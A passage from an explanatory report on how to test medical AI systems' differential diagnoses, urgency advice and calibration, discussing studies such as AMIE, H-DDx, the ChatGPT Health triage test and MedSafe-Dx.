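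Long lists also reward guessing. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, since replaced, on 50 teaching cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The cases typically run to about 1,080 words, but the model was given only about the first 40 words of each. The correct diagnosis came first in 12% of cases and in the top three in 14%, but in the top ten in 42%. The cases were newer than the model's training data, so memory does not explain the result. An LLM did the grading, and one of the four journal examples in the paper looks borderline, so the 42% may be a little high. Even so, a tester should also run the system on each patient's opening sentence alone and publish that score beside the full one, to show how much the rest of the conversation contributed.

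A system's list and a doctor's list should be the same length when they are compared, because a doctor who writes three conditions has fewer chances to include the correct one than a system that writes seven. AMIE's lists were generally longer than the doctors', and Brodeur and colleagues cut each pair to the shorter length, mainly so that length would not reveal the source. Raters judged the two lists equally good for 67 of the 98 patients, the doctor's better for 18 and AMIE's better for 13. But the patients had seen AMIE's full lists, and 15 of its 88 correct diagnoses were in fourth place or lower. Evaluators should therefore use shortened lists to compare a system with doctors, but score safety on the lists that patients receive.

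A count of hits is also a poor measure of whether the remaining items make sense. In *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, a 2020 study of Babylon's symptom checker, three doctors rated whole lists from poor to excellent without knowing who or what had written them. They could rate a list poor for leaving out the most important conditions or for including diseases unrelated to the symptoms. Two of the three worked for Babylon. Blinding reduces the risk of bias, but an independent panel would be better.

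### What counts as a match

To use any of these formulas, someone must decide whether an item on the list is the correct diagnosis. AMIE's evaluators used the Bond/Graber scale, which comes from a 2012 evaluation of diagnostic software. A score of 5 means the list contains the actual diagnosis, 4 means it contains something very close but not exact, and lower scores mean the list comes less close. Two physicians scored each list separately, then resolved their differences by discussion.

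Of AMIE's 98 lists, 80 scored 5, eight scored 4, eight scored 3, one scored 2, and one scored 1. Accuracy is 82% if only exact matches count, and 90%, the figure the study reports, if very close matches count too. Which figure is fairer depends on what the eight very close matches would have led the patients to do.

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) uses two measures to score the system's leading diagnosis. The strict measure requires it to match the primary diagnosis in the key, while the looser one accepts a match with any condition in the reference differential. The looser measure is a reasonable test of plausibility, but if a patient is having a heart attack and the reference differential includes reflux, a system that answers "reflux" passes.

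### Matching by machine

A test with thousands of lists produces more matching decisions than clinicians can make by hand, so most large studies automate them.

One method is to use a list of synonyms, so that "acid reflux" and "gastro-oesophageal reflux disease" count as the same diagnosis. *CLINICALMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of hospital cases, had ten LLMs from different families each propose synonyms. The researchers merged these with an existing medical vocabulary, and three clinicians corrected the result. Anyone can inspect such a list, but a correct answer will still be marked wrong if its wording isn't on the list.

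Another method converts each diagnosis to a code in the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) and compares the codes. *H-DDx* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used software to find the 15 nearest entries for each diagnosis and had GPT-4o choose among them. The codes matched clinicians' codes for 93.1% of 101 diagnoses, compared with 71.3% without GPT-4o. The paper describes the errors as harmless because they fell under the right parent heading, but in its error table the software coded "transient fatigue" as heat fatigue, which belongs to the chapter on injuries.

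Different scoring methods can rank systems differently. Wei and colleagues scored the same ten-item lists once by ICD code and once by a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has since been replaced, was the best model they tested, with a top-10 accuracy of 68.0% by code and 56.5% by similarity. GPT-4.1-mini narrowly beat GPT-4o by code (56.5% to 55.7%) but lost by similarity (39.8% to 48.2%).

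The most flexible method is to use an LLM as a judge. For their top-5 scores, Lim and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each predicted diagnosis was correct, without defining how close a match had to be. In one case, the true diagnosis was a spontaneous rib fracture, and a model whose list included "rib fracture" scored zero.

LLM judges do well on narrow tasks. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), one judge identified the position of a diagnosis in a list with a precision of at least 0.95, based on a clinician's check. Scoring the quality of a whole differential is harder for both LLMs and experts. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that an LLM jury's scores correlated with an expert panel's at 0.68 for the main diagnosis and 0.52 for the differential. When a second human panel rescored some of the cases, its scores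 correlated with the first panel's at only 0.40 and 0.11, respectively. Some of the disagreement between LLM judges and experts is therefore disagreement among experts. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a median agreement of 0.83 across 13 studies, but one judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time agreed with the majority only 51% of the time.

A judge can also be strict on one set of cases and lenient on another. Buckley and colleagues had three LLMs apply the Bond/Graber scale to responses that physicians had already scored. On the journal cases, the physicians gave 88% of the available points on average, GPT-5 gave 80%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77% and Claude Opus 4.6 71%. On emergency department cases, Claude gave higher scores than the physicians, so no fixed correction to its scores would work for both sets. Further training on a fifth of the physician-scored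 cases worked better, raising a smaller model's agreement with physicians on the journal cases from 82% to 92%, the same as agreement between physicians.

That 92% counts any score within one point of the physicians' as agreement, which is too forgiving for a safety test. If a judge matched the physicians except that it raised all eight of AMIE's 3s to 4s, agreement would be 100%, but AMIE's accuracy would rise from 90% to 98%. Lowering the eight 4s to 3s instead would reduce accuracy to 82%, again with 100% agreement.

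The direction of the errors also matters. In *ROUNDS* (2026), two resident physicians checked 35 diagnoses that an LLM judge had accepted as matches and 35 that it had rejected. They agreed with the judge on 80.7% of ratings. The judge rarely missed a valid match, but the physicians confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted. If that rate held across a whole test, an accuracy the judge scored at 70% would really be about 48%. The sample is small, but an error of that size is worth ruling out.

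An audit should therefore sample accepted and rejected matches separately and report the error rate for each. The clinicians should not know what the judge decided, as in *ROUNDS*. *AI Consilium* (2026) argues for checking a judge separately on every criterion, since good agreement on factual completeness does not guarantee the same on safety. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) ran a matcher with fixed rules alongside its LLM judge. Cases where two such methods disagree are a sensible place to start reading.

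Testers should also include some lists they know are worthless, to see how high those score. In the study by Hou and colleagues, two older medical models scored zero for their diagnoses on the English cases, yet an LLM judge gave their differentials about 38 out of 100. A score of 45 from that judge would be only about 7 points above theirs.

### Credit for near misses

Exact matching treats "common cold" and "migraine" as equally wrong answers for a patient with flu. Lim and colleagues designed H-DDx to distinguish between these errors. It uses ICD-10, which groups conditions into chapters, sections, categories and subcategories. H-DDx expands both the answer key and the ranked list by adding every heading above each condition. It then calculates precision and recall on the expanded sets, averages each over all cases, and combines the two averages using the F1 formula.

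The researchers tested 22 models, most of them since replaced, on 730 synthetic cases, with five diagnoses per case. MediPhi, a small medical model, came 20th on top-5 accuracy with 66.6% but second on the hierarchical score with 0.353. Claude Sonnet 4 came first on both, with 83.9% and 0.367. The paper concludes that conventional scores undervalue specialised medical models.

The evidence for that is weaker than the jump in rank suggests. All 22 models scored between 0.289 and 0.367, so small differences could move a model many places. The two scores also use different answer keys, since top-5 accuracy checks for one final diagnosis and H-DDx compares the list with a whole reference differential. One patient in the study had bronchiectasis, a permanent widening of the airways. GPT-4o listed the disease but scored 0.21. MediPhi scored 0.57 without listing it, largely because it named bronchitis,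 tuberculosis and lung cancer, which were also in the reference differential. The omission would probably do the patient little harm, since MediPhi's list would also send her to a doctor.

A more serious problem is that ICD groups diseases mainly by organ and cause, which says little about urgency. Suppose a patient is having a heart attack and the system names a single other condition. Using the category, section and chapter levels, the H-DDx formula gives these scores:

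| Condition named instead | Headings shared with heart attack | Score | What a reader would reasonably do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable angina | Section and chapter | 0.67 | Rest and book an appointment |
| Torn aorta | Chapter | 0.33 | Call an ambulance |
| Varicose veins | Chapter | 0.33 | Nothing urgent |
| Collapsed lung | None | 0 | Go to an emergency department |

The highest score goes to an answer that could keep the patient at home. An answer of "collapsed lung" scores zero, although it would get the patient to a hospital, where an electrocardiogram would probably reveal the heart attack.

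A near miss is harmless if it leads the patient to the same kind of care, equally soon, and the doctor is still likely to order the right tests. Listing "rib fracture" when the correct diagnosis is "spontaneous rib fracture" is usually harmless. Listing "cold" when the correct diagnosis is "flu" is harmless for most healthy adults, but not for someone with a weakened immune system, who may need antiviral drugs within a day or two. The answer key should therefore list the acceptable near misses for each patient.

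### How a good average can hide a dangerous list

The correct diagnosis had an average position of 2.0 on the AMIE lists that contained it. That average leaves out the ten patients whose lists did not contain it, so it would be the same even if all ten had been emergencies. They probably were not, because clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care. MRR includes the ten as zeros, but missing a cold lowers the score as much as missing a lung clot.

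In a hypothetical group of 100 people with chest tightness, 95 have reflux and five are having a heart attack. System A shows everyone only reflux. Its top-1 accuracy is 95% and its MRR is 0.95. System B shows everyone heart attack first and reflux second. Every list from System B contains the correct diagnosis, but its top-1 accuracy is 5% and its MRR is about 0.53. System A also scores higher on precision, F1 and nDCG.

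A tester who compared the two systems on those averages would choose System A, even though it misses every heart attack. System B is not a good product either, since it would frighten 95 people who have reflux. Recall for heart attack alone is 0% for System A and 100% for System B, and testers should publish that figure for every must-not-miss condition.

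## Testing for missed emergencies and unsafe advice on urgency

A person with chest tightness whose list of possible diagnoses includes heart attack still has to decide whether to go to hospital tonight. The ranking can't settle that because it doesn't account for how much harm a delay would do. SAEM's *Developing a Case-Specific Differential Diagnosis* (2008), an emergency medicine chapter, teaches students to consider life-threatening diagnoses as well as the likely one. An AI system must also consider both, and base its urgency advice on that assessment.

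### How small a risk justifies emergency care

Suppose a system can tell the patient either to go to an emergency department now or to wait. Let p be the probability that the patient has something that needs emergency care. Waiting does harm only if there is an emergency, and going does harm (a bill, a lost night, a fright) only if there isn't. If C_miss and C_over stand for those two costs, the expected costs are:

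waiting: p × C_miss

going now: (1 − p) × C_over

They are equal at

p* = C_over / (C_over + C_miss)

and above that threshold the patient should go. If a needless visit costs 2 and a missed emergency costs 100 (illustrative figures), p* is 2/102, or about 2%. The invented 52-year-old has a 13% chance of a heart attack or lung clot. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 13 and going now a cost of 1.74, so the patient should go, although reflux ranks first.

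The system has to add up the probabilities of the dangerous conditions before comparing the total with the threshold. Four conditions at 1% each make a 4% chance of an emergency, but a system that checked each one separately against a 2% threshold would advise the patient to wait.

How bad a miss is compared with a false alarm is a value judgement. An emergency physician interviewed in Relias Media's *Patients with Nonspecific, Atypical Symptoms Could Be Misdiagnosed* would consider a lethal or serious condition once it is at least 1% likely. Using 1% as the threshold for sending people to hospital would treat a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. C_miss should include only the harm caused by the delay, which is large for a heart attack and small for a slow-growing tumour. Testers should agree on these values with clinicians and patients before they see any results, then repeat the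 analysis with other ratios. The formula works only if the probabilities are right. A system that puts heart attack at 1% when the true figure is 8% will keep people at home who should have gone to hospital.

### What to count

| Measure | Calculation |
| --- | --- |
| Must-not-miss recall | Patients with a dangerous condition whose list includes it / all patients with that condition |
| Under-triage rate | Cases with advice less urgent than the answer key / all cases where that error was possible |
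| Over-triage rate | Cases with advice more urgent than the answer key / all cases where that error was possible |
| List–advice mismatch | Outputs that put the risk of an emergency above the threshold but do not advise emergency care / all outputs that put it above the threshold |

Recall becomes ambiguous when the answer key for one patient includes several dangerous conditions. If the key includes heart attack, lung clot and torn aorta, a list with only lung clot passes a test that requires at least one of them but fails a test that requires all three. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) applies the stricter test, counting a list as complete only if it includes every must-not-miss diagnosis.

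The rubric in *ClinDEF* (2025), a framework for testing clinical reasoning in LLMs, gives a differential 0 out of 10 if it omits the most dangerous diagnosis. The principle is sound, but the rubric also allows 6 points for a list of two conditions that omits a must-not-miss condition, so two raters could give the same list different scores, 6 and 0. A model can also recover the lost points through the final diagnosis, which is worth 30.

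The mismatch rate is necessary because a system can list heart attack, then advise an appointment next week, and still count as a success on recall.

### Adding a search for dangerous conditions

Ma, Giuffrè and colleagues (2026), in *A safety-oriented hypothetico-deductive framework for AI-assisted differential diagnosis*, describe AegisDx, a system for doctors that looks for must-not-miss conditions as a separate step. Several LLM components share the work:

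1. They generate a broad differential.
2. They screen explicitly for dangerous conditions.
3. They check the reasoning against medical evidence that the system retrieves.
4. They set out what to do next.

In 78.0% of cases from the Annals of Emergency Medicine, AegisDx's top three diagnoses included at least one of the physicians' must-not-miss conditions, compared with 52.0% for GPT-oss-120B, the model inside AegisDx, working alone. AegisDx also had the correct diagnosis in its top three more often (85.7% against 68.6%), so including must-not-miss conditions more often did not reduce its top-three accuracy.

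These gains are large, but the measure is lenient because a list can pass with one dangerous condition while missing another. Even so, the top three contained no dangerous condition in 22% of cases. The comparison is also between the whole system and a bare model, so the retrieved evidence may account for some of the improvement. Running AegisDx without its screening step would separate the effect of screening from that of the evidence.

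Physicians then compared AegisDx with GPT-5, which has since been replaced, on 43 real emergency department notes from the Yale New Haven Health System, without knowing which system had produced each output. The average safety score was 4.55 out of 5 for AegisDx and 4.31 for GPT-5. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (adjusted p = 0.0002), but a system that averages 4.55 could still produce a few dangerous lists of diagnoses. The test also used clinicians' notes rather than patients' own messages.

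### The ChatGPT Health test

The most widely reported test of a chatbot's urgency advice comes from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health on 9–11 January 2026, days after its launch. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with measurements such as vital signs and blood results and one with symptoms and history only. They tested each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and gender, whether there was a barrier to care, and whether someone played down the symptoms, for a total of 960 responses.

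The prompt asked for a short explanation, one of four letters for urgency, and a confidence percentage, which turned out to be no guide to whether the letter was right. It also told the system to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Three physicians set the correct levels from published guidelines and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Half the vignettes had one correct level, with these results:

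| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Not urgent enough | Correct | Too urgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 6.2% | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 1.2% | 76.9% | 21.9% |
| Go to an emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 51.6% | 48.4% | |

The bottom row shows the headline result, that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. It gave 64 responses to four vignettes about two conditions, and 33 of them under-triaged the emergency. Of those 33, 28 were for an asthma attack and five were for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin.

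A peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, so the team added textbook cases of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta. ChatGPT Health sent all 128 of the added cases to an emergency department. Pooling the two sets gives an under-triage rate of 17% (33 of 192), although the team ran the extra cases on 27 January, possibly on a different version of the product. Both the original 52% and the pooled 17% depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither is a rate for emergencies in general. The 16 variants of each vignette add little information because most of them did not change the advice, a point also made in the peer review file.

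The failures are mismatches between diagnosis and advice, and they are hard to dismiss. In the ketoacidosis case, ChatGPT Health correctly identified the condition as early or mild but still advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. All five errors occurred in the version that included blood results. Given symptoms alone, it sent all 16 variants to an emergency department. In the asthma case, it noted a warning sign in the blood gases, then reassured the patient, who could still speak in full sentences. Girish Nadkarni, who co-wrote the study, told OPB in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the trouble lay in complicated cases with an "element of time".

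The remarks that played symptoms down mattered only in borderline cases, where the physicians had accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency. The advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses with such a remark and in 8 of 240 without one. The study reports an odds ratio of 11.7, but this doesn't mean that a shift was 12 times as likely. The raw rate quadrupled, from 3.3% to 13.3%, and the odds ratio is larger because it compares responses within the same vignette. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent advice, and only three of the 480 borderline responses fell below the lower acceptable level, although eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* reported that the remarks made less urgent advice much more likely. The result is good evidence that a bystander's opinion can sway the system but weak evidence that it led to dangerous advice.

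The study also checked whether a banner with crisis support appeared when users described suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 variants that omitted blood results and vital signs, and in none of the 16 that included them. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Nadkarni called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", which is too strong a description of the results across all seven scenarios. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses where the user had identified a method and in 23 of 96 where the user had active thoughts but no method, and most of that difference comes from two scenarios. It was still unreliable in both groups.

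OpenAI welcomed independent research but said the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, which it continuously updates, according to Pulse. It told CNBC that the tool is meant for a conversation with follow-up questions, eWeek reports. The product ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini, according to the study log. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by June 2026 OpenAI had given free users a newer model, which the company said matched its best ones on its own health evaluations. The study therefore shows that one version of the product gave unsafe advice on particular emergencies, but it is weak evidence about the version people use now.

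In their reply to reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted that requiring a chatbot to answer with a single letter might suppress the hedged advice it would otherwise give. But they argued that 51.6% was probably a lower bound, because real users provide less complete and less organised information than the vignettes did.

### The same emergencies in other formats

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same 60 vignettes, without the added remarks or barriers. The models received the original prompt, the original prompt without its answer instructions, and a version rewritten as a patient might type it. They answered the rewritten version once in free text and once with a single letter. Two LLM judges converted the free-text answers into letters.

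Accuracy across all 60 vignettes varied little with the format, from 78.7% to 84.4%. Under-triage varied much more on the four emergency vignettes that the headline result was based on. It was 17% with the original prompt, 35% without the answer instructions, 50% when the patient's message was answered in free text, and 21% when the same message was answered by choosing a letter. The table gives the number of responses that advised going to an emergency department immediately, with both counts where the judges disagreed.

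| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, all variants | Six models, original prompt | Six models, free text | Six models, patient's message, one letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with blood results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

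In every free-text miss, the model still advised same-day care, which the judges had to score as "within 24–48 hours" because the scale has no option between that and "now". For ketoacidosis without blood results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. People with type 1 diabetes usually have a glucose meter, so this advice is usable. For asthma without measurements, the models advised going to urgent care or an emergency department within hours.

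Doctors disagree about whether same-day care is good enough for the asthma patient. The original study classified the case as an emergency, but the physician who audited the replication disagreed. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite raised carbon dioxide, low oxygen and weak airflow as signs of approaching respiratory failure. Those measurements appear in only one of the two asthma vignettes, and the six models chose the emergency department for that vignette every time they had to answer with a letter. The disagreement therefore matters much more for the vignette without measurements, and one physician's audit of a small sample cannot settle it.

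The March version of the paper attributed the failures to format rather than the models' ability, but the October version withdraws that as a general claim. It also notes that the 17% and 52% figures are not directly comparable, because ChatGPT Health fell short only once on the four prompts that were identical in both studies. The replication shows that an under-triage rate can triple when the test changes how the system must answer. It can't show that ChatGPT Health's failures were artefacts of the test, because it tested models directly, without the settings and instructions that OpenAI adds to its product.

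The 50% figure gives little support to Ramaswamy and colleagues' lower-bound argument. The rewritten messages kept every fact from the vignettes, so they did not test how the models handle incomplete information. Most of the increase also disappeared when the models answered the same message with a letter.

Tests of a patient-facing product should let the system answer in its normal format, on an urgency scale that includes "today". Testers should give any condition attached to the advice its own score, based on whether the patient can check it at home and whether the advice still works at 11 p.m., when the clinic is shut. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also want testers to script the patient's answers to follow-up questions. In their test, 60% of free-text responses made the need for more urgent care depend on information the model did not have, and the test ended before any patient could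 supply it.

### Misses and false alarms in newer models

*MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (Cortico Health Technologies, October 2026) reports results for more recent models. In this benchmark, 20 models read the kind of summary a family doctor might receive before a visit, for 900 synthetic patients. The models list up to five diagnoses for each patient and can flag one as dangerous. A model misses a serious case if it flags no diagnosis or flags one that isn't serious.

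| Model | Serious cases missed | Benign cases flagged as serious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 (older) | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small, older) | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (small, older) | 49.4% | 6.9% |

The two newest models in the table miss about as many serious cases as GPT-5.2 but raise fewer false alarms. Llama raises the fewest false alarms but misses half the serious cases, so it is hard to judge a model from either column alone.

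The benchmark weights a full miss seven times as heavily as a false alarm. With that ratio, the formula gives a threshold of 1/8, or 12.5%, so the invented patient at 13% would only just qualify for emergency care. The ratio is stricter than it looks, because the benchmark classes a case as serious when a dangerous condition is plausible and a guideline would recommend acting on it, which can be true at probabilities well below 12.5%.

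An earlier version took each case's urgency from a severity rating for the disease. An audit against a reference based on medical literature found that 37 of 142 labels were wrong, mostly because patients with the same disease differ in urgency. Anaemia is usually routine, but anaemia with black stools in someone taking a blood thinner may mean internal bleeding. The developers replaced the labels with rules based on each patient's findings. Testers who build a must-not-miss set from a list of disease names will make the same mistake.

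Cortico, which builds clinical software, acknowledges large limitations. AI models, including some in the ranking, helped write the reference used to check the rules. Cortico also excluded cases it could not label reliably, and in its audit the models' answers to such cases were unsafe more often (27.0% versus 14.8%). A miss rate of 2% therefore probably understates the rate for complicated patients.

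### A baseline from hospital doctors

A model's miss rate is easier to judge when compared with that of doctors. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* compared diagnoses from ten late-2025 models, all since replaced, with those that doctors recorded on the wards of a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Panels of two specialists reviewed 300 patients' records and agreed on the correct diagnoses. By the study's measure, 22% of the ward diagnoses were a severe safety risk, compared with 10 to 11% for the six best models and 15 to 18% for the other four.

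A jury of three LLMs, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored the diagnoses. Each juror saw a diagnosis and the panel's answer, but not the patient's record or who had made the diagnosis. It rated the harm that could follow if doctors acted on the diagnosis, from 1 (critical harm likely) to 5 (minimal risk). The researchers averaged the three ratings and counted averages below 2 as severe.

The jury was about one point stricter than human experts. To correct for this, the researchers used 330 human ratings to fit a curve that converts each juror's scores to the experts' scale while keeping their order. After the correction, with a cut-off of 2.5, severe risks fell below 3% for the wards and for every model. This cut-off was also more demanding, roughly equal to 1.5 on the jury's own scale, so the drop reflects both the correction and the stricter cut-off. The ranking of wards and models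 is therefore better supported than the figure of 22%.

There are also reasons to doubt the size of the gap. The researchers chose 161 of the 300 cases because the models and the ward disagreed, although the ward's rate was 20% in the other 139. According to the text, the threshold applied to the safety rating, but according to the table caption, it applied to a composite that also includes the quality of the differential. If the caption is right, ward doctors lost points for not writing out a full list, which they often had no time or reason to do.

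The panels could also be wrong. When the most senior specialists reviewed 20 cases in which the models and the panel disagreed most, nine of the ten models scored higher than the original panel. Some of the models' apparent safety failures were therefore probably the panel's errors.

The patients were also in hospital already, with scans and blood tests on record, so the comparison is only a rough guide to advice given to someone at home.

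## Testing whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Before relying on a threshold for emergency care, a tester has to check the probabilities that the system compares with that threshold. If a system gives patients an 8% chance that they are having a heart attack, about eight in every hundred of them should be having one. This agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration. Calibration needs its own test because a system can have good recall and safe average advice and still be badly calibrated.

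### Three signals that can disagree

A system can express confidence as a number, such as 55% for reflux. It can also express it through wording, since "this is reflux" is a stronger claim than "this could be reflux". The third signal is how widely the probability is spread over the list, which entropy measures:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of condition i. Entropy is zero when one condition has all the probability and highest when every condition is equally likely. The invented patient's list has an entropy of 1.81 bits, out of a possible 2.32 for five conditions. A list with reflux at 96% and the other four at 1% each would have 0.32 bits. Entropy doesn't depend on which condition has which probability, so the patient's list would still have 1.81 bits if reflux and heart attack swapped probabilities.

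Testers should record all three signals, because they can come from different steps in the software. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), a study of how models gather clinical evidence, obtained probabilities through a separate request and cautions that they are not the model's internal belief. The request listed 8 to 12 candidate diagnoses plus "other", so the model could assign probability to unlisted conditions.

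Wording is even easier to distort. In *Possible or Definite?* (2026), three LLMs summarised and revised clinical documents that contained uncertain diagnoses. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time and turned about two in five of the uncertain diagnoses they retained into definite claims. A product that generates a differential and then rewrites it in plain language could lose the word "possible" in the same way. Patients may react to the wording more than to the number, so testers should compare the final text with the probabilities behind it.

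### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose a system gives its top diagnosis 80% for each of ten patients and is right for six of them. Its confidence is 20 percentage points too high. Real systems state many different probabilities, so testers usually sort the predictions into ten bins of similar confidence and average the gaps:

expected calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

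N is the number of predictions and nₘ is the number in bin m. All ten predictions in the example fall in one bin, so the error is 0.20. Taking the absolute value removes the direction of the error, so it helps to also report mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive when there is overconfidence.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each stated probability and what happened:

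Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here oᵢ is 1 if diagnosis i was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

| Stated probability | Penalty for each of the six right | Penalty for each of the four wrong | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The diagnoses are the same in every row. A system that states one number for every patient scores best by stating 60%, the true frequency. Stating 80% scores worse than stating 50%, which requires no knowledge of the patients.

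*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure closer to patient harm, the unsafe confident error rate. This is the share of all answers that are wrong and given with confidence at or above a chosen threshold. With the threshold at 80%, the rate in the example is 40% for the system that states 80% confidence and zero for the one that states 60%.

### Why a calibrated system can still rank badly

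If the causes of chest tightness at a clinic had exactly the frequencies in the invented list, a system that showed that list to every patient would be perfectly calibrated. But it would rank heart attack fourth for everyone, including the 8% of patients who were having one.

The missing property is discrimination, meaning that patients who have a condition get a higher probability for it than patients who do not. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a heart attack received a higher probability of one than a randomly chosen patient without. The clinic's system scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. Halving every heart attack probability would leave any system's AUROC unchanged but would ruin good calibration. A discrimination score therefore cannot substitute for a calibration test, as *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) points out in its review of medical calibration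 research.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well stated confidence separates right diagnoses from wrong ones, with lower scores being better. Suppose 60 of 100 top diagnoses are right. A system that states 60% confidence for all of them scores 0.24. A system that states 90% for 50 of them (45 right) and 30% for the other 50 (15 right) scores 0.15. Both systems are perfectly calibrated, but only the second system's numbers help a reader decide which diagnoses to doubt.

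The Brier score barely changes when a model understates the risk of a rare emergency. If eight of 100 patients are having a heart attack, stating 8% for everyone gives a score of 0.0736 for that condition, and stating 1% gives 0.0785. But if patients are sent to hospital when the stated chance of a dangerous condition reaches 2%, and heart attack is the only dangerous candidate, all eight go in the first case and none in the second. The problem also arises in practice. *Aletheia* (2026), a small diagnostic model designed to run offline in poorly resourced clinics, had its worst calibration on critical conditions.

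Testers should check the probabilities of must-not-miss conditions separately, which takes a lot of data. Confirming that a stated probability of 8% is right to within three percentage points requires about 300 patients who were given that figure. Many studies examine only the top diagnosis, which gives little information about the rest of the list. In *DDX-TRACE*, models divided their probability among four diagnoses, and several models gave a substantial share to clinically unacceptable ones even when the list also included a plausible one.

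### AMIE's confidence, turn by turn

Brodeur and colleagues logged AMIE's working differential after each turn of its conversations with clinic patients, along with the probability it stated for each condition. An LLM extracted the probabilities and judged which conditions matched the final diagnosis. The researchers compared the 55 conversations that ended with the correct diagnosis ranked first to the other 43.

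As the conversation went on, the probability of the top diagnosis rose and entropy fell in both successful and unsuccessful conversations. Accuracy improved only in the successful ones and ended about where it had started in the others. Neither confidence nor entropy was associated with accuracy, so a product that stops asking questions once its top diagnosis reaches a set probability might do so as readily with a wrong diagnosis as with a right one.

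Brodeur and colleagues compare the unsuccessful conversations to premature closure, in which a doctor settles on a diagnosis and stops considering alternatives. They also cite studies in which doctors' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy or to the difficulty of the case. The comparison is reasonable, but the study did not test it. Some of the 43 patients may have needed an examination or a blood test that no chat could provide, which would explain why accuracy stayed flat. But confidence should not rise when the decisive evidence is missing. The sample was also so small that the study could have missed a modest link between confidence and accuracy. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 models, which Google has since replaced.

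Research outside the clinic also gives reason to distrust confidence that grows during a conversation. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) found that a model became more overconfident on the second turn, and that many of the answers it became more confident in had changed from right to wrong. Persuasive follow-up messages made calibration much worse.

*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) proposes that a model's confidence should match its accuracy at every turn and should rise as useful information arrives. To test the second requirement, evaluators can add turns in which the simulated patient answers "I'm not sure" and check whether confidence rises anyway. The paper also found that models were about equally accurate on a dialogue and on a summary of it, but their confidence behaved very differently. Good calibration on written vignettes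 is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will be well calibrated when it interviews users.

### Confident errors and empty hedges

Confidence ratings are of little use if nearly all of them are the same. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave each chatbot 112 psychiatric vignettes, written as messages from the affected person or someone close to them. Each message was meant to contain everything needed to judge urgency. The chatbots chose one of four levels, from routine care to immediate assessment, and rated their own confidence.

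They under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time advising assessment within 24–48 hours. Of the 1,665 available confidence ratings, 95.6% were high, including those for all 23 under-triaged cases, so a rule that sent low-confidence answers to a clinician would have caught none of these errors.

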